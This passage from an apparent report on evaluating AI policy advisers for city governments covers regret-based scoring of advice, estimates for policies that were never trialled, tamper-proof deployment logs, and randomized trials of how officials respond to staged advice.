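- Tutoring works as planned and is worth £2 million a year more than it costs. Adopting it at once gains £10 million, and piloting it first gains £7.6 million.
- A clinic's new appointments system has a design fault. Under a five-year contract, the fault would lose £1 million a year. A pilot would reveal it, and the corrected system would gain £1.5 million a year for the remaining four years, or £5.6 million after the cost of the pilot.
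- A mentoring scheme achieves nothing and would lose £1.2 million a year.

Declining is worth nothing in every case. Adopting was therefore right for tutoring, piloting for the appointments system and declining for mentoring. The table shows the regret, in millions of pounds, of three fixed rules and two imaginary advisers:

| Advice | Tutoring | Appointments | Mentoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
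| Always adopt | 0 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Always pilot | 2.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Always decline | 10.0 | 5.6 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Adviser A: adopt, adopt, decline | 0 | 10.6 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Adviser B: adopt, pilot, pilot | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Adviser A chooses the best action twice and "always pilot" does so only once, but A's single mistake is so severe that its average regret is almost four times as high. Ranking them by the number of correct choices would have wrongly put A first.

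Piloting was best for the appointments system because the pilot led to a better design. A pilot of coaching only provides information, so it is never the best choice in hindsight. It would still have the lowest average regret over all the effects that the original forecast allowed, at £3.3 million, compared with £9.6 million for declining and £14.6 million for adopting.

"Always pilot" does well on proposals close to break-even and badly on emergencies or cheap reminder texts, so its overall score depends largely on the mix of cases. Evaluators should therefore report regret separately for each kind of case. They should also include a tougher baseline, a spreadsheet that takes the average effect in similar trials and applies the value-of-information formula, because a city has little reason to use an adviser that does no better than that.

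### Policies that nobody tried

Evaluators knew the value of every action in the invented cases, but real records are much less complete. If a city turned down a proposal, there is no result to score. If it adopted a programme everywhere with no comparison group, nobody knows what the programme achieved. Even where officials ran a trial, evaluators know only one of the results it could have produced.

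So evaluators need a model to estimate what past advice to run a pilot was worth. If they accept that the true effect of coaching was 4.5 points, a pilot with 4,000 people would have had about an 81% chance of showing a gain above the 3.1-point threshold. Expansion would have been worth £12 million over the remaining four years, so the advice to pilot was worth about 81% of that, or £9.7 million. (The benefit to people coached during the pilot roughly covers the cost of the evaluation.) If the council would have acted on a good result only half the time, the advice was worth £4.9 million.

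No historical record can show which of those figures is right, so evaluators should publish scores under several assumptions. The ranking is fairly reliable if one adviser has lower regret than another under all of them, but if the order changes with the council's assumed willingness to act, the backtest hasn't shown which adviser is better.

If a policy was never trialled, the evaluators need a forecast of what it would have done. Someone who hasn't seen the advice should base this forecast on similar trials and give a wide range of possible effects. The forecast shouldn't come from the adviser, because an adviser that overrates every programme would then seem right to recommend adopting them. Simulated participants are also a poor basis for the forecast. When Batistoni and colleagues simulated two vaccination trials without using any data from them, the models' estimates of vaccination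 rates were off by up to 75 percentage points.

### Checks after deployment

Once officials are using the adviser, the city can collect cases that are free of leakage by keeping a log. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes a similar system for economic statistics, which records models' forecasts before the official figures come out. For policy advice, each entry should include the question, the documents supplied, the version of the model, the forecast with its range, the recommendation and what the official decided. It should also say when a result is due and who will find it. Nobody should be able to edit an entry later.

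A city that gets 20 results a year would need 25 years to collect 500. Fifty such cities with a shared log could collect that many in six months, once results began to arrive. Cruder faults can show up in the log much earlier. For example, if 95 of the last 100 replies recommended a pilot, someone should check whether the adviser is still taking the details of each case into account.

Results will come mostly from programmes that officials adopted or piloted, so it will be hard to tell from the log when the adviser was wrong to reject a proposal. A city could learn more by occasionally piloting a proposal chosen by lottery from those the adviser narrowly rejected. The city should lose little on average by running these pilots, because the adviser judged the proposals almost worth testing.

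Accurate advice may still fail to improve decisions. To test whether it helps, a government could randomly assign some officials to receive a blueprint and others a forecast with a staged recommendation. Their reactions may change over time as they come to accept the advice automatically, ignore it, or learn when to trust it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

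Randomizing each question separately would therefore be a mistake. An official who learns from staged advice on Monday to ask for a comparison group may ask for one on Tuesday too, even after receiving a blueprint, and the trial would understate the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning officials to a style of advice over time. Some would get staged advice throughout, some would never get it, and others would start or stop at different dates. Evaluators could then check whether those who stopped had learned to propose tests themselves or had become dependent on the adviser. The system should also store the staged advice it doesn't show, so that evaluators can compare it with what officials did unaided.

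This method assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial and that advice to one official doesn't affect another. A government would have to keep the same version of the model and, because colleagues share memos, might need to randomize whole departments.

The value of the resulting policies would take years to measure and would vary widely. The trial could measure sooner whether officials set up a comparison group. If 20% do so after a blueprint and 30% after staged advice, the trial would need about 290 officials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomizes whole departments rather than individual officials. More comparison groups would add results to the log for scoring, but they wouldn't prove that decisions had improved.
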